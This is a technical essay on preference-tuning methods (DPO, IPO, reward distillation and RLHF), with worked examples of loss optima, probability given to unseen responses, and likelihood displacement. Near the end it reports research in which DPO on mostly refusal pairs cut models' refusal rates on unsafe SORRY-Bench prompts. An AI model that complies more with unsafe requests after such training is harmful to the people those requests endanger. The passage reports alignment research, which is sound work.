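L_IPO(π) = E[(h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2β))²].

For a preferred response, the DPO loss keeps falling as h grows, while the IPO loss is lowest at h = 1/(2β) and rises beyond it. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, writes the IPO loss as (βh − ½)², which is lowest at the same h. In this form, IPO trains βh, the difference in implicit rewards, towards one half.

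Azar and colleagues consider two responses, one unanimously preferred to the other, and a reference policy that gives each a probability of 50%. Half the time, a response is compared with itself, and its win rate in those comparisons is 50%. The preferred response wins all its other comparisons, so its average win rate is ¾ and the other's is ¼. IPO therefore gives the preferred response a probability of σ(0.5/β).

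The table extends the calculation to a pair on which 80% of people prefer y₁. It shows the probability each loss gives to y₁ at its optimum.

| Loss and data | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, true preference share | 0.53 | 0.80 | >0.99 |
| DPO, one label for y₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DPO, one label for y₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO, true preference share | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| IPO, one label for y₁ | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
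| IPO, one label for y₂ | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.01 |

β controls the IPO policy even when there is only one label. IPO doesn't correct a wrong label, though; it limits how far that label can move the policy. At β = 10, the wrong label hardly matters. At β = 0.1, it reduces the probability of the better response to 0.7%, not much better than DPO's zero.

The table also shows that the two methods need different settings of β. In DPO, an implicit reward difference of one half means that 62% of people prefer the first response. IPO thus treats a single label much as DPO would treat a 62–38 split. At equal β, IPO will look more cautious than DPO partly because its targets are smaller.

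Softening the labels in the logistic loss also produces a finite solution. If developers replace each label with a 90–10 split, DPO's optimal difference in implicit rewards is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Statisticians have used a similar fix for Bradley-Terry rankings, adding a small fraction of a win to each side of every possible pairing. Ford's graph then has a path from every response to every other, but the resulting ranking can depend on the fraction chosen.

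IPO has a particularly simple solution for log-linear policies, in which h is a weighted sum of differences between features of the two responses. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) shows that training then becomes ordinary linear regression, with weights

θ = (1/(2β)) (XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀ1.

Each row of X holds the feature differences for one recorded pair, and 1 is a column of ones. Here β only scales the weights, so halving it doubles every weight. If some choice of weights orders all the pairs correctly, DPO has no finite solution on the same data.

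### Tests with three and four responses

Azar and colleagues tested both losses on small bandit problems, which have a few possible actions and no prompt. The first test had three actions, a, b and c, and compared each pair once. Action a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. The policy had one adjustable number per action. They trained it for 18,000 steps with Adam, a standard optimizer, and repeated each run with 10 random seeds.

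At every β tested, DPO ended up always choosing *a*, as Ford's condition predicts, since *a* never loses. IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large. For a uniform reference policy, the exact IPO solution raises the log-odds of *a* over *b*, and of *b* over *c*, by 1/(3β). The probabilities of *a*, *b* and *c* are therefore 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 with β = 1, and 0.96, 0.03 and 0.001 with β = 0.1.

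The second test involved an action that never wins. Azar and colleagues consider this case less disruptive but much more common, because when there are many possible responses and little data, many responses will appear only once or a few times. They report that DPO reduces the probability of such an action to zero for every β, while IPO reduces it gradually as β falls.

The printed dataset can't produce that result. It contains two comparisons: a beats b in one and b beats a in the other. Action c doesn't appear, so both losses depend only on the ratio between the probabilities of a and b. The parameter that controls c has a gradient of zero, so training wouldn't change it. The same dataset appears in the November 2023 version of the paper and in the 2024 conference version.

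Adding one comparison in which a beats c cancels DPO's pull towards the reference policy. With a uniform reference policy, DPO's loss is lowest when a and b are equally likely and c has zero probability, whatever β is. IPO also keeps a and b equally likely, but gives c a probability of 0.32 at β = 10, 0.23 at β = 1 and 0.003 at β = 0.1. DPO removes c after one lost comparison, even though one labeler's choice is weak evidence of how good c is.

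The conference version adds a test with four actions and preferences that contain a cycle. The first action beats the second 99% of the time, while the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each 75% of the time. The fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. With β = 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth action and DPO favoured the first. Azar and colleagues argue that DPO favoured the first because the 99% preference heavily skews its estimate.

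That explanation is incomplete. If all pairs are equally common, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards rank actions by their total wins, because each action's predicted wins must equal its actual wins at the minimum of the loss. The first action's win shares against the other three add up to 1.49, and the fourth's add up to 2.25. The exact DPO optimum at β = 0.1 would then give the fourth action more than 99.9% of the probability. Unequal sampling of the pairs, a small random sample of labels or incomplete optimization could explain the reported result, but the paper doesn't describe the sampling for this test. Unanimous labels therefore provide a stronger case against DPO than this example does.

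### Does a separate reward model protect RLHF?

Unanimous labels also make a reward model's optimal scores infinite, but Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids infinite scores in practice because its reward model is underfitted. Training stops or regularization limits the scores while they are still finite, so the second stage weighs the KL penalty against a finite reward. They argue that DPO loses this protection because it skips the reward model. They do not measure the effect, but cite earlier work in which regularizing the reward model was important.

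Having two stages does not by itself provide this protection, because a reward model and a DPO policy minimize the same logistic loss. Suppose both stop training when the loss on a pair is 0.31. The reward model's scores then differ by 1, and with β = 0.1 the RLHF optimum raises the log-odds of the preferred response by 10. The DPO policy's implicit rewards also differ by 1, so its log-odds rise by 10 too. Underfitting favours RLHF only if reward models stop at smaller reward differences than DPO policies do, or if reinforcement learning stops before it reaches its optimum.

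Both are plausible. A PPO run moves the policy a finite distance even if the reward is extreme, and developers can stop the run early. Small changes in a language model's per-token log-probabilities can also produce a large implicit reward difference, because they add up over the response. Raising the log-probability of a 300-token response by 10 takes an average increase of 0.033 per token. Fisch and colleagues add that developers can easily regularize an explicit reward model.

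But developers can stop DPO early too, as Azar and colleagues acknowledge. Choosing when to stop is difficult because the same stopping time applies to pairs on which the policy is already overconfident and pairs it has barely learned.

Statistical theory for DPO also relies on bounded scores. Wills and colleagues (2026) assume that every true preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, and their finite-sample guarantees apply to clipped scores, which can't exceed a fixed size. Without such a limit, unanimous samples can produce infinite estimates even when the true log-odds are finite.

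### What IPO changes in the goal

IPO's optimum differs from RLHF's even with unlimited data. In the earlier three-response example, the rewards were 1, 0 and −1, and RLHF with β = 1 gave probabilities of 0.70, 0.26 and 0.05. If the three responses are equally common as opponents, their average win rates are 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30, and IPO with β = 1 gives probabilities of 0.47, 0.38 and 0.15. Lowering IPO's β to 0.20 recovers the RLHF policy because the rewards and the win rates are both evenly spaced. With rewards of 5, 1 and 0, no single β would recover it, because the gap between the first two rewards is four times the gap between the last two, while the first gap in win rates is only 2.6 times the second.

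Which goal is better depends on whether unanimous preference indicates a large improvement. Suppose everyone prefers an answer without a typo to the same answer with one. The log-odds are infinite, though the improvement is tiny. Win rates don't measure the size of the improvement either, but they limit the influence of agreement. But if Bradley-Terry rewards measure how much people value an answer, IPO compresses the largest differences, which may be the ones a developer cares about most.

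IPO's objective also depends on which responses each answer is compared with. Suppose 55% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 95% prefer B to C. A majority prefers A to each alternative. If all three responses are equally common in μ, however, B's average win rate is 63% and A's is 55%, because B beats C by a wide margin. If C makes up only 10% of μ and A and B share the rest equally, A leads by 53% to 52%. Adding weak answers to the comparison pool can therefore change which answer IPO favours. When Bradley-Terry holds, such changes affect the size of the gaps between answers but not their order. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that earlier studies of alignment methods as voting rules neglected the effect of sampling.

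Drawing opponents from the current policy changes the goal again. The survey reports that an online version of IPO is equivalent to Nash-MD, an algorithm that treats preference learning as a game between policies.

The survey also describes IPO as free of a preference model, since its derivation doesn't assume Bradley-Terry. But a single IPO policy can't represent a preference cycle because, as Wills and colleagues note, the earlier condition on any three responses applies to every method based on score differences. IPO instead averages the cycle into win rates, which may be a sensible compromise.

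IPO does not restore the full KL penalty either. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that IPO's loss controls the ratio between the two responses' probabilities but not how far each probability moves from the reference policy. If both probabilities fall by a factor of a thousand, the loss is unchanged. Azar and colleagues and Song and colleagues both show that IPO leaves the policy as free as DPO does to change the probability of a response that appears in no comparison. *C2-DPO* (2025) derives DPO's loss from a problem that applies the KL penalty only to responses in the dataset.

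### IPO and softer targets on language models

Azar and colleagues left tests on language models to future work. Fisch and colleagues later compared DPO and IPO with a method that brings back an explicit reward model, which they call reward distillation. They first train a reward model r̂ on the comparisons. They then fit the policy with the loss

E[(r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂) − βh(y₁, y₂))²].

The reward model thus sets a finite target for the policy's implicit reward difference on each pair. These targets work as softened labels whose strength can vary between pairs. IPO is the special case in which every preferred response has a reward of 1 and every rejected one has 0, apart from a factor of two in β. If the true reward were known and the pairs covered all prompts and responses, the distilled policy would be the RLHF optimum. In practice the reward model learns from the same limited labels,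 so its scores are useful only if its training has kept them reasonable.

The experiment used Reddit summaries and models from Google's PaLM 2 family. Fisch and colleagues trained an oracle reward model and used it to relabel all the summary pairs and later to score the finished policies. To create a misleading pattern, they selected sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. They tried several values of β for each method, from 0.01 to 100 for DPO, and used a validation set to choose among the policies.

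On unbiased data, reward distillation performed about as well as DPO and IPO. On biased data it did significantly better than both, particularly in versions that also guarded against errors in the reward model. So finite targets alone gave no clear advantage on unbiased data after the researchers tuned β and selected policies by validation, which already protects DPO somewhat against overfitting. When the labels favoured length, IPO's fixed target did not make up for a poor estimate of quality. Because a single model supplied all the labels, the experiment is better evidence about systematic bias than about pairs on which people disagree.

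## Early 2024: the data leave the reward of unseen responses free

IPO and softened labels keep the policy finite on pairs that people have compared, but they don't determine how probable other responses should be. For a language model, nearly all possible responses are unseen. The 2023 equivalence proof needs comparisons that connect every response to every other. Without them, many policies share the lowest DPO loss. In April 2024, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al.) argued that this makes DPO riskier than RLHF, because DPO can end at policies that RLHF can't produce. The paper's proof relies on a reference policy that gives some responses zero probability. With an ordinary language model as the reference, an unrestricted reward model has the same freedom as DPO, so any difference between the methods must come from how networks generalize or how training proceeds.

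### Many policies with the same loss

Take the earlier prompt with responses A, B and C, reference probabilities of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, and β = 1. Suppose the dataset compares only A with B, and 73% of people prefer A. The DPO loss then depends on the policy only through the ratio π(A)/π(B), and it is lowest when A is 2.72 times as probable as B. If c is the probability of C, every policy of the form

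(0.73(1 − c), 0.27(1 − c), c)

has this ratio and the same loss, 0.58. The true rewards are 1, 0 and −1, so C is the worst response. The table shows four of these policies.

| Policy (A, B, C) | Implicit reward of C minus that of A | True expected reward | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.26, 0.05) | −2.0 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| (0.60, 0.22, 0.18) | −0.5 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| (0.37, 0.13, 0.50) | 1.0 | −0.13 | 0.28 |
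| (0.07, 0.03, 0.90) | 3.2 | −0.83 | 1.16 |

The first row is the RLHF optimum for the true rewards. In the last row, C's implicit reward is 3.2 higher than A's, although its true reward is 2 lower. More labels on A and B would not help, because all four policies predict those labels equally well.

Testing on new comparisons of A and B wouldn't reveal the problem either. Wills and colleagues define contextual preference accuracy as the share of comparisons in which training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one. They warn that this accuracy alone doesn't show that the policy generates better responses. All four policies in the table score 73%, the highest possible value here.

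Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) give the general rule in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. If a policy minimizes the DPO loss, we can multiply the probabilities of all responses in the data for a given prompt by the same factor, divide the remaining probability among the other responses in any way, and get another policy that minimizes the loss. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) had already pointed out that the policy can be arbitrary on responses the data don't cover.

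Responses in the data can have some of this freedom too. If labelers compare A with B and C with D, but neither A nor B with C or D, the loss fixes the ratio of probabilities within each pair but not how probability is divided between the pairs. With only one labeled pair for a prompt, the loss fixes a single ratio for that prompt.

*C2-DPO* describes the problem as one equation with two unknown probabilities. In its numerical example, the target odds for the preferred response are 10 to 1, β = 1, and the reference policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.01. The preferred response must then be 20 times as probable as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.20 and 0.01 satisfy this, but so do 0.002 and 0.0001, which make both responses much less probable than under the reference policy.

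IPO also leaves the probability of unseen responses free. In an appendix, Azar and colleagues consider three responses with a uniform reference policy and a dataset that never includes the third. The IPO loss sets a bounded target for the ratio between the first two but doesn't constrain the probability of the third, so it has infinitely many minimizers. With the 73% preference and β = 1, the minimizers are all the policies (0.56(1 − c), 0.44(1 − c), c), where c is the probability of the third response.

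Azar and colleagues prove that the minimizer is unique if the compared responses come from a distribution with the same support as the reference policy. This is a mild assumption for an infinite dataset, because a language model gives every finite text some probability, so responses sampled from it would eventually include every such text. A finite dataset can't satisfy the assumption for any realistic response length.

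### Does DPO have solutions that RLHF lacks?

Theorem 4.1 of Xu and colleagues states that every policy RLHF can produce from a dataset also minimizes the DPO loss, and that some policies RLHF cannot produce minimize it too. The proof assumes that PPO, which they use for the reinforcement-learning stage, reaches the exact optimum.

The inclusion follows from the same substitution as Proposition 4 above, because the RLHF optimum for a best-fitting reward model also minimizes the DPO loss. Xu and colleagues warn that if such a reward model wrongly gives a strange response a high score and RLHF learns to produce that response, the resulting policy minimizes the DPO loss too. Removing the reward model therefore doesn't rule out this kind of failure.

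To show that the subset is proper, they give a counterexample with three responses. The reference policy gives A and B 0.5 each and C zero, and the dataset contains one comparison, in which A beats B. If the trained policy gives A probability a and B probability b, its DPO loss is

log(1 + (b/a)^β).

This is lowest when b = 0 and a is positive, so the policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) minimizes the DPO loss even though it mostly answers C. RLHF can't produce this policy. The reference policy gives C zero probability, so any policy that sometimes answers C has an infinite KL penalty. RLHF produces (1, 0, 0) instead.

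The argument fails if the reference policy gives C a positive probability. A standard language model does, because its output layer assigns a positive probability to every possible next token. Rafailov and colleagues also assumed that the reference policy gives every response a positive probability in the theorem that relates policies to rewards, so the equivalence proof does not cover the counterexample.

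Change the reference policy to 0.4995 for A, 0.4995 for B and 0.001 for C, and set β = 0.1. Now consider a reward model that scores C 0.84 above A and puts B infinitely far below both. It fits the one comparison perfectly, and its RLHF optimum is (0.1, 0, 0.9). A reward error of less than one point is enough to make RLHF produce the supposedly unreachable policy. (The infinite score for B comes from the unanimous label and has nothing to do with C.)

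The same construction works for any dataset. A policy that gives every response some probability is the RLHF optimum for its own implicit reward. If the policy also minimizes the DPO loss, that implicit reward fits the comparisons as well as any reward model can. Every such DPO solution is therefore an RLHF solution for a best-fitting reward model. Xu and colleagues proved that every RLHF solution is also a DPO solution, so the two sets of solutions are identical.

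Azar and colleagues had already used this argument in both directions. It holds only if the reference policy gives every response a positive probability and the reward model can represent any function. For the last policy in the table, the reward model scores A, B and C at −1.70, −2.70 and 1.50. Those scores predict the preference between A and B perfectly, and reinforcement learning with β = 1 turns them into a policy that answers C 90% of the time.

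### Which solution training selects

A policy can minimize the loss even if training is unlikely to reach it. The easiest case to calculate is a reward model with a separate adjustable score for each response, all starting at zero. Each step of gradient descent on the comparison of A and B raises the score of A and lowers that of B by the same amount. The gradient for C is zero. Training ends when the scores are 0.5, −0.5 and 0, because the difference of 1 between A and B matches the 73% preference. The RLHF optimum is then the reference probabilities multiplied by e^0.5, e^−0.5 and 1 and divided by their new total, 1.10, which gives (0.60, 0.22, 0.18).

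We now train a DPO policy with one adjustable number, or logit, per response. The probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. The policy starts at the reference policy, so every implicit reward is initially zero. Gradient descent again raises A's logit, lowers B's by the same amount, and leaves C's unchanged. The policy also ends at (0.60, 0.22, 0.18). The two methods also agree for other values of β, because DPO moves the logits for A and B by 0.5/β in opposite directions and RLHF divides the scores by β.

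In this simple setting, DPO treats the unseen response C as if its reward were halfway between those of A and B, and doesn't drift towards it. The result is also close to the most cautious policy that fits the comparison. That policy, which has the smallest KL divergence from the reference policy, gives C a probability of 0.22.

Kim and colleagues prove that a gradient step on the DPO loss leaves the probability of an unseen response unchanged, but they treat each response separately and ignore the requirement that probabilities add up to one. In the example, C falls from 0.20 to 0.18 because A gains more than B loses. If the reference policy instead gives A 0.10, B 0.70 and C 0.20, the same training raises C to 0.25 because B loses more than A gains. RLHF with the learned scores makes the same change.

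One-sided labels produce a much larger shift. If the only label is that A beats B, A's score grows without limit and the policy approaches (1, 0, 0). The probability of C goes to zero although nobody has judged C. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) in the counterexample also minimizes the loss, but this training procedure would never reach it.

The same thing probably happened in a larger test by Azar and colleagues, with 1,000 equally good actions and 1,000 random comparisons. On average, about 13% of the actions would appear in no comparison. With a small β, DPO gave nearly all the probability to a few actions that had happened to win and almost none to the rest, including those without any data.

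### Where the methods can differ

The exact match depends on separate parameters for each response, equal starting scores and an ideal reinforcement-learning stage, none of which real training has. A DPO policy starts with an implicit reward of exactly zero for every response, but a reward network usually starts with a new output layer with random weights, so its initial scores vary. Training on A and B also changes the score of C through the weights the responses share.

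Language models also share weights across responses. Kim and colleagues took one gradient step on one comparison. The preferred response became more probable, the rejected one became less probable, and the probabilities of unrelated responses hardly changed. A response similar in meaning to the preferred one became noticeably more probable, although it wasn't in the data. A reward network also generalizes, but not necessarily in the same way, so the two networks can match on A and B but differ on C.

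A restricted reward class can determine C's reward without any data on C. Suppose the reward depends only on the number of factual errors, and A has none, B has one and C has two. The preference for A over B implies that each error lowers the reward by one point, so C's reward must be 2 below A's. RLHF then produces the probabilities (0.70, 0.26, 0.05), the true optimum. But if the reward depends only on length, and A has 100 words, B has 50 and C has 250, the same preference implies that every 50 words add one point. C's reward is then 3 above A's, and the RLHF policy outputs C 88% of the time.

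An unrestricted DPO policy would still allow any value of c in both cases. The RLHF solutions are therefore a proper subset of the DPO solutions here, as Xu and colleagues claimed, but the reason is the restriction on the reward model, not the KL penalty. The smaller set is an advantage only if the restriction is a good one. A DPO policy whose implicit reward had to follow the same rule would make the same choice as RLHF. Restricting the policy can also make the two methods differ. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives a case with three responses in which RLHF recovers the true reward exactly but DPO ends at a different policy.

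An imperfect reinforcement-learning stage can even protect RLHF from reward-model errors by failing to reach the optimal policy. Suppose the reference policy produces a response once in a billion samples, and the reward model wrongly scores it 3 points above everything else. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies that response's probability relative to the others by e^30, or about 10^13, and produces almost nothing else. A PPO run that draws a million samples will probably never generate the response, so the wrong score will not affect training.

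### What the KL penalty can correct

Xu and colleagues point out that PPO applies the KL penalty to responses outside the preference data. DPO never does this, so training can differ even when the two methods have the same set of possible solutions.

Suppose shared weights have pushed both policies to (0.07, 0.03, 0.90) for A, B and C, and the reward model has the sensible scores of 0.5, −0.5 and 0. The DPO loss is already at its minimum, so training on the comparison of A and B doesn't change the policy. RLHF samples from its policy, and most of the samples are C. It subtracts a penalty, β log(π/π_ref), from the score of each response, which gives 2.2 for A, 2.2 for B and −1.5 for C. C's score is too low to offset its penalty, so reinforcement learning lowers the probability of C until all three values are equal, which happens at (0.60, 0.22, 0.18).

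RLHF can't correct the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model gives C a score of 3.7 instead of 0, the three values after the penalty are all 2.2, so the bad policy is now the optimum and RLHF stays there. Sampling more responses doesn't help, because the reward model gives each new copy of C the same wrong score.

A larger β limits the damage from errors in the reward model, but it also reduces the improvement from correct scores. If the reward model overrates C by e points, the optimal policy overstates the odds of C against A by a factor of exp(e/β). An error of one point multiplies the odds by about 2.7 when β = 1, and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

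A more targeted approach lowers the reward where the data are thin. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, and subtracts an uncertainty term that grows as a response's features move away from directions the data cover well. The paper also adds this term to a DPO-style loss, as a margin equal to the difference in uncertainty between the two compared responses. Unseen responses never enter that margin, so if the policy is unrestricted, their probabilities remain as free as they were without it.

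### A synthetic test with eight prompts

Xu and colleagues tested their argument on a small artificial problem with eight prompts and eight possible responses. The best response to the first prompt was the first response, the best response to the second was the second, and so on. They generated random preferences consistent with this rule, covering only a few pairs of responses for each prompt. The policy and the reward model were small neural networks.

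Both DPO and the reward model gave high values to some responses outside the data. In the clearest case, DPO raised the probability of such a response from 0.11 under the reference policy to 0.23. PPO gave a low probability to the responses outside the data that Xu and colleagues highlighted, and it learned the best response to each prompt despite the errors in its reward model. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the explicit KL penalty.

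The rise to 0.23 is unlikely to be a direct effect of the DPO loss. With separate parameters and a uniform reference policy, gradient descent can only lower the probability of an unseen response, because the changes to the logits of the compared responses add up to zero, so their combined probability can't fall. The reference probability of 0.11 is close to the uniform value of 0.125. Unless the reference policy was very uneven on the other responses to that prompt, the most likely cause is that all eight prompts share the weights of the network's hidden layers.

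The increase is also small in terms of reward. Xu and colleagues used β = 0.1 in their main language-model experiments. If they used it here too, the increase from 0.11 to 0.23 corresponds to an implicit reward of 0.07. A reward model with an error of that size could lead RLHF to the same probability.

The test shows that DPO can favour an unseen response in practice, but not how common this is. The paper illustrates the result with one set of policies and doesn't report the number of runs, the training settings, the dataset size, or how often DPO raised or lowered the probability of unseen responses. The test also doesn't show whether the KL penalty prevented this in PPO, because there is no PPO run without the penalty, and the reward network, the optimizer or the stopping time may have contributed. Xu and colleagues' language-model experiments, in which PPO generally did better, are more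 realistic but vary even more factors at once.

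## 2024 to 2025: why the probability of preferred responses falls and where it goes

DPO training often lowers the probability of the preferred responses, even while the loss falls and the policy gets better at ranking the responses in the recorded pairs. In 2023, Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the DPO paper, posted training logs in which both the preferred and the rejected responses lost probability, as Yan, Miao and colleagues note in *3D-Properties* (2025).

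Suppose β = 0.1, and training lowers the log-probability of the preferred response by 10 and that of the rejected response by 30. Their implicit rewards are −1 and −3. The difference is 2, so the loss on the pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.13, but the policy is now 22,000 times less likely to write the preferred response. The probability that these two responses lost must have gone to other responses, nearly all of which do not appear in the training data.

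The loss allows the preferred response's probability to fall because it depends only on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, but this doesn't explain why training would lower it. When every response has its own parameter, gradient descent on a single pair always raises the preferred response's probability. Most explanations of the fall therefore start from the parameters that responses share.

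Some of the fall would happen under RLHF too. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses before preference training. If that worked perfectly, the preferred responses would look like samples from π_ref, and their average log-ratio would be

E over y ~ π_ref of [log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π),

which is negative for any policy other than π_ref. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts an argument from this formula that DPO inevitably makes preferred responses less likely. "Inevitably" is too strong, since the reference policy never matches the preferred responses exactly. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found sets of pairs on which the preferred responses became more probable, and they also found falls in models that had skipped the fine-tuning.

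### A policy that only counts words

Fisch and colleagues described an extreme case in May 2024. They assumed that no response appears in more than one preference pair and that each response has its own parameter. Under these assumptions, a policy minimizes the DPO loss exactly when it gives every rejected response zero probability and every preferred response more than zero. Each preferred response could have a probability of only 10⁻⁵⁰, and the policy could put nearly all its probability on text that nobody has compared.

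They analyzed a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, to show how training might approach such a policy. Each word i has a score θᵢ, and its probability at every position is proportional to exp(θᵢ). The probability of a response is the product of its words' probabilities. Let Δᵢ be word i's count in the preferred response minus its count in the rejected one. Each gradient step adds a positive multiple of Δ to the scores. If all scores start at zero, they always equal τΔ, where τ grows during training.

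In a small example, the vocabulary has three words, "good", "bad" and "film", and each response has two words. The preferred response is "good film" and the rejected one is "bad film", so Δ is 1 for "good", −1 for "bad" and 0 for "film". The table shows the probabilities as τ grows, with the loss for β = 0.1.

| | Start | τ = 1 | τ = 2 | τ = 3 | τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
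| "good film" (preferred) | 0.111 | 0.163 | 0.102 | 0.045 | 0.007 |
| "bad film" (rejected) | 0.111 | 0.022 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | <0.0001 |
| "good good" (unseen) | 0.111 | 0.443 | 0.751 | 0.903 | 0.987 |

The preferred response's probability rises at first and then collapses. Both responses contain "film", so its score never changes, but probability shifts from "film" to "good" at every position. The most likely response becomes "good good", which repeats the word that best distinguishes the pair. Fisch and colleagues prove in general that the log-probability of the preferred response, minus that of the most distinguishing word repeated to the same length, equals τk for some k ≤ 0.

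The size of k depends on how similar the two responses are. If each has twenty words and they differ in only one, k is −19. Each unit of τ then widens the gap between them by only 2, while the preferred response falls by 19 relative to the repeated word. If each has twenty distinct words and they share none, k is zero and each unit of τ widens the gap by 40.

Fisch and colleagues also prove that an upper bound on the preferred response's probability falls throughout training. But the bound starts at 1, far above the actual probability, so the actual probability can rise for a long time before it falls. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words in the example above, the probability of "good film" would keep rising until τ reached about 10.8, by which point the loss would have fallen to 0.11. The propositions are therefore better evidence about the results of long training than about its early steps.

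### When two gradients point the same way

Real language models take word order into account, but they also use the same weights for both responses. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, meaning the directions in parameter space that raise each one fastest. A small DPO step on the pair moves the parameters along g_w − g_l. To a first approximation, this changes

- log π(y_w|x) in proportion to ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l, and
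- log π(y_l|x) in proportion to g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖².

Suppose g_w has length 1, g_l has length 2, and their inner product is 1.6. The log-probability of the preferred response then changes by −0.6 and that of the rejected response by −2.4. The gap grows by 1.8, which lowers the loss, but both responses become less likely. If g_w has length 2 and g_l has length 1, both become more likely, which is a problem when the rejected response is unsafe. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this gradient entanglement and derives the conditions under which it occurs for a general class of losses based on the gap between two responses.

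The probability of the preferred response may fall when the two responses in a pair have nearly the same text, because their gradients probably have a lot in common. According to Razin and colleagues, Pal and colleagues proposed in *Smaug* (2024) that a small edit distance (few changes needed to turn one response into the other) causes the fall. Feng, Qin and colleagues add in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) that the push away from a similar rejected response partly cancels the push towards the preferred one.

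Feng and colleagues argue mainly from the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two probabilities. The derivative for the rejected response is larger once training has made that response the less likely of the two, relative to the reference policy. Yan and colleagues derive a similar ratio, π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x), and conclude that DPO degrades into merely suppressing rejected responses. I don't think the ratio supports so strong a conclusion. If the preferred response has probability 0.4 and the rejected one 0.001, the derivative for the rejected response is 400 times larger, but a given percentage change in its probability is also an absolute change 400 times smaller. With respect to log-probabilities, the two derivatives are equal and opposite. How each probability changes depends on the shared weights, whose effect g_w and g_l describe.

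Yan and colleagues' toy experiment is more informative because its policy was a small network with shared weights. The experiment used four prompts and ten responses, two of which never appeared in the comparisons. The preferred responses gained probability early in training and then lost it, while the two unseen responses gained probability.

Ren and Sutherland (2024) describe a related "squeezing effect" in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, in which running DPO for too long makes even the desired outputs less likely. A training step that lowers the probability of one token raises the logits of all the others in proportion to their current probabilities. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, a step of size 1 against the last token changes them to about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The most likely token gains about ten percentage points, mostly from the two middle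 tokens, because the rejected token had only one point to lose.

When the preferred and rejected tokens follow exactly the same text, raising the preferred token's probability cancels this side effect. After the two responses diverge, this cancellation stops, and shared weights can make the distribution sharper for the preferred response too.

This suggests that rejected responses that already have low probability under the policy are the most harmful. Yan and colleagues tested the idea on mathematics problems with a 13-billion-parameter model. When the model had generated both responses in each pair, the share of its solutions that earned full marks from GPT-4 rose from 32% to 37%. When both responses came from elsewhere, the share fell to 27%. With a 33-billion-parameter model, it rose from 44% to 47% with either kind of pair. The outside pairs also differed in content, because they set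 textbook solutions against a weaker model's attempts, so low probability may not be the only cause of the drop.

### From "No" to "Yes"

Razin and colleagues call this fall "likelihood displacement" and studied which responses become more probable as a result. In their simplest experiment, each prompt contained a statement, and the model answered with a single token whether it agreed. They trained on one prompt at a time and averaged the results over ten prompts. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", some of the probability moved to "No" and "Never".

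Some displacement was harmless. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as lowercase "yes" took its place. IPO produced similar results to DPO.

The explanation lies in how a language model computes logits. The model summarizes the text so far in a hidden vector, and a token's logit is the inner product of that vector with the token's output vector, called its unembedding. A DPO step on a single-token pair moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. Any other token's logit rises if its unembedding points in that direction.

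In a one-dimensional example, the unembeddings are −1.5 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives +0.5, and moving the hidden vector by that amount changes the logits by −0.75 for "Never", −0.5 for "No" and +0.5 for "Yes". "No" rises relative to "Never", which matches the preference label, but "Yes" rises relative to both.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the hidden vectors. Let H_w and H_l be the sums of the hidden vectors at each token of the preferred and rejected responses. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

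CHES = H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖².

This has the same form as the condition on gradients above, with hidden vectors in place of gradients. The derivation treats hidden vectors as freely adjustable and sets some coefficients to one, so it needed an empirical test. The researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. Preferred responses gained probability in low-scoring groups and lost it in high-scoring ones, with larger losses at higher scores. Edit distance, the measure Pal and colleagues had suggested, didn't predict the fall.

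DPO can make a model refuse fewer unsafe requests even when the training pairs rank refusals above compliance. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT each write two responses to unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model ranked refusals above answers that complied, and a reward model broke ties. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

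The models had already refused most prompts, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. Such pairs don't show how a refusal compares with a harmful answer. The models had to generalize from preferences for one refusal over another, and they often became more likely to comply.

### Does an explicit reward model avoid this?

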